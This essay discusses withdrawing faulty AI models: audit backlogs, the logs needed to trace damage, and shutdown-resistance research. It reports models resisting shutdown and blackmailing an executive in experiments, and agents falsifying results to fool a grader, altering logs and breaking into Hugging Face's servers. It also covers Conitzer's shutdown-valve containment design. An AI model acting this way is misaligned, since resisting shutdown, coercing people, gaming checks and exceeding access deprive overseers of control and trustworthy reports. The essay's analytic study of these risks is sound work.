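Checking a model's past work can be a bigger job than replacing the model. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has written 40,000 changes to a bank's software over two years, and checking each one takes half an hour. That is 20,000 hours, or about a year's work for ten people. If the bank can show that the fault arrived with a version that wrote only 5,000 of the changes, the job shrinks to 2,500 hours, or about six weeks for the same ten people, though they will still miss some flaws. Most of the saving comes from knowing which version made each change.

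Some decisions are easier to reverse than others. A bank can reconsider a loan it refused, if it kept the application, but by then the applicant may have sold the business. A hospital can't take back a drug dose. People also act on a model's decisions, and others act on what those people did, so the effects get harder to separate from everything else.

This backlog grows for as long as a model stays in use, even if customers could switch to another one in an afternoon. A good fallback keeps the bank working, but someone still has to review the 40,000 changes. Collingridge's idea that wide use makes mistakes harder to correct therefore applies even when a model is still easy to withdraw.

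### Records that would let someone trace the damage

To find what a withdrawn model affected, an investigator would need to know:

- which version of the model produced each output, and under which system prompt;
- what the model received and what it did, including any use of outside services;
- where the output went, such as the products that contain its code;
- which credentials the model could reach;
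- which later models learned from its output.

Someone also has to keep these records long enough, in a place the model can't alter. Anthropic could find incidents from April in late July only because it had kept the transcripts. Part of the reconstruction of the Hugging Face attack came from logs on the attacker's side. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's account of recovering about 17,600 actions from logs on a code sandbox the agent had used.

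OpenAI's agents tried to falsify the record of their own work, mainly to fool the automated grader. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describes his part in an outside review by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research. Agents had planted false results in more than 7% of the transcripts, though those the reviewers saw were small and easy to spot. The agents also changed some logs within their reach. The reviewers didn't see them alter the master copy, which is the main reason to trust the rest of the account.

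Even so, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) note in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that their data left out a small fraction of the relevant activity. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, too much for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates and questions that the review covered.

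Hugging Face also relied on AI for its investigation, and had a problem that others cleaning up after a model might face. It first sent the attack logs to leading hosted models, but their filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, on its own machines. Hugging Face advises others to have such a model tested and ready before an incident. An organization that depends on AI to trace what a faulty model did needs a fallback for the investigation as well as for the model's usual work, ideally one unlikely to share the fault.

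### Experiments on shutdown and replacement

All of this assumes that the model does not resist removal. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behavior in AI systems, began publishing tests of whether models would allow a shutdown. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes a later version by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues as the most comprehensive so far.

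Thirteen models worked through a list of math problems. Partway through, each was told that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it went on to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

Telling the models to comply with shutdown made a large difference. The rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when also told to comply even if it interrupted the task, and 2% of the time when told that shutdown took priority over everything else.

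Anthropic tested something closer to replacement in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). A model handling email at a fictional company learned that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Many models threatened to expose the affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

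### Were the scenarios fair?

The obvious criticism of the shutdown test is that it gave models conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to accept being shut down before they could. Researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the test with three models and explained exactly how to comply. According to Thorstad, the resistance disappeared completely, even when the researchers told the models they were being shut down so that they could be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. This is evidence against self-preservation as the cause, since a model trying to protect itself should have resisted more after learning that.

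Palisade replied that unclear instructions couldn't be the whole explanation, because some models kept resisting after it clarified them. It also reported more resistance when a model learned that it would never run again, which seems to conflict with DeepMind's result. The two groups used different wording and mostly different models, so both findings may be right. But one added sentence cut the rate from about 90% to zero, so the model seems more likely to have misjudged which instruction took priority than to have a settled aim to stay on.

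Critics of the blackmail test said that Anthropic's scenario left the model almost no option except blackmail. Anthropic largely agreed, saying it had deliberately closed off other options and knew of no such behavior in real use. In Anthropic's defense, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, and in 6.5% where it wrote that it was probably a test. A direct instruction not to do this kind of thing cut Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%, which is still alarming for a model that was supposed to follow its instructions.

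Thorstad also doubts how much the shutdown study can support, because it was one study of one task, nothing harmful would have happened if the models had kept running, and most of the remaining resistance after the added instructions came from Grok 4. He accepts that some future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations, but thinks nobody has shown that they would resist when their own actions were about to cause a catastrophe. That is a fair limit on the evidence, but a developer also needs withdrawal to work for ordinary faults, and a model that ignores a shutdown command 2% of the time would be a serious problem for a company running a million copies.

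The models with these high rates all date from 2025. The 2026 incidents give some evidence about newer models, though nobody designed them as tests. When an internal Anthropic model worked out that it had broken into a real company, it stopped without being told to, which neither of the two older Claude models did. Anthropic warns against reading much into three isolated cases. According to Greenblatt, some agents in the Hugging Face attack deliberately ended their own runs so that others could learn how the grader worked, which doesn't look like self-preservation. Those agents still frustrated OpenAI's first clean-up, but their persistence at their tasks is enough to explain that.

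### Why an aim might give a reason to resist

Thorstad describes a proof by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent whose off switch someone may press. The agent can leave the switch alone, or raise or lower the chance that someone presses it.

Suppose the agent values staying on at 10 and being off at 0. If it leaves the switch alone, there is a 50% chance that someone presses it, so the agent gets 5 on average. If it can cut that chance to 10%, it gets 9 on average. An agent that preferred being off would raise the chance instead. Under Thornley's assumptions, any agent that prefers one outcome to the other will interfere with the switch when it can.

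One of the assumptions is that the agent cares only about the results, not about whether it tampered with the switch. Thorstad questions this with the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but drops it when he asks, so a preference can depend on a request. The experiments fit this fairly well, because most models complied once the request was clear. They are weaker evidence about a model with hidden misalignment, which might comply only while it was too weak to resist.

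Thorstad also points out that an AI may have many goals, and that a catastrophe would ruin some of them. An AI that places any real weight on people's welfare would have a reason to accept shutdown if carrying on would kill them. His argument doesn't show that developers can reliably give an AI such goals.

### An AI whose main goal is to be shut down

Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, takes the opposite approach. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), he discusses giving an AI the main goal of being shut down and a second goal of doing useful work. He credits earlier papers with the basic idea.

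The AI would run inside two sealed software environments, one within the other, with an off switch between them. Developers would make the inner environment just weak enough for an AI with any worrying ability to get out. An ordinary AI couldn't reach the switch, so it would do its work, but a dangerously capable one would reach it and turn itself off.

Conitzer sets out what would have to be true for this to guarantee safety:

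1. For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is enough to get out of the inner environment.
2. Developers try an AI between those two levels before they build the dangerous one.
3. That AI does get out and press the switch immediately.
4. People then stop building stronger AI.

If all of these assumptions hold, nobody ever builds the dangerous AI, because a weaker one will have switched itself off first and people will have heeded the warning. Conitzer calls them rather strong. The second fails if capabilities jump. The third fails if training doesn't reliably give an AI the goal its developers intended, which is the original problem of misalignment. The fourth depends on people giving up a product they want, and Conitzer worries that they would instead make the inner environment harder to escape and try again.

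He also considers that such an AI might work well for years, become essential, and then one day find a way to switch itself off. People could perhaps go back to slightly less capable models, if the sudden loss didn't do too much damage first. But if the AI had found its way out because of some widely publicized discovery, the older models might be able to use it too and would then switch themselves off as well. Conitzer suggests designing escape routes that an AI either finds at once or never finds. That would make a late shutdown less likely, but a customer would still want a fallback that doesn't have the same goal.

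### What this means for the first critical try

The argument that developers get only one critical try includes the claim that a misaligned AI would have a reason to prevent correction. The experiments support a weak version of that claim. Some models have avoided shutdown to finish a task, although as far as anyone knows nobody trained them to do so. The experiments don't establish that more capable models would do this despite clear instructions, or that models would do it when the stakes were catastrophic.

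They don't test whether an AI could become capable enough to defeat humanity, or whether such an AI could stop people from withdrawing it. The 2026 incidents come slightly closer, because breaking into other companies' servers is a skill an AI would need to copy itself out of its developer's reach. Anthropic says none of its models did this. OpenAI ended its agents' runs and locked away their weights, and its main difficulty seems to have been finding all the versions.

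One of the three outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That could be right if later agents become better at hiding what they do, but developers may also watch their agents more closely and catch the next attempt sooner. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Like the other safeguards, that monitoring has so far faced only agents that wrote down fairly openly what they were doing.
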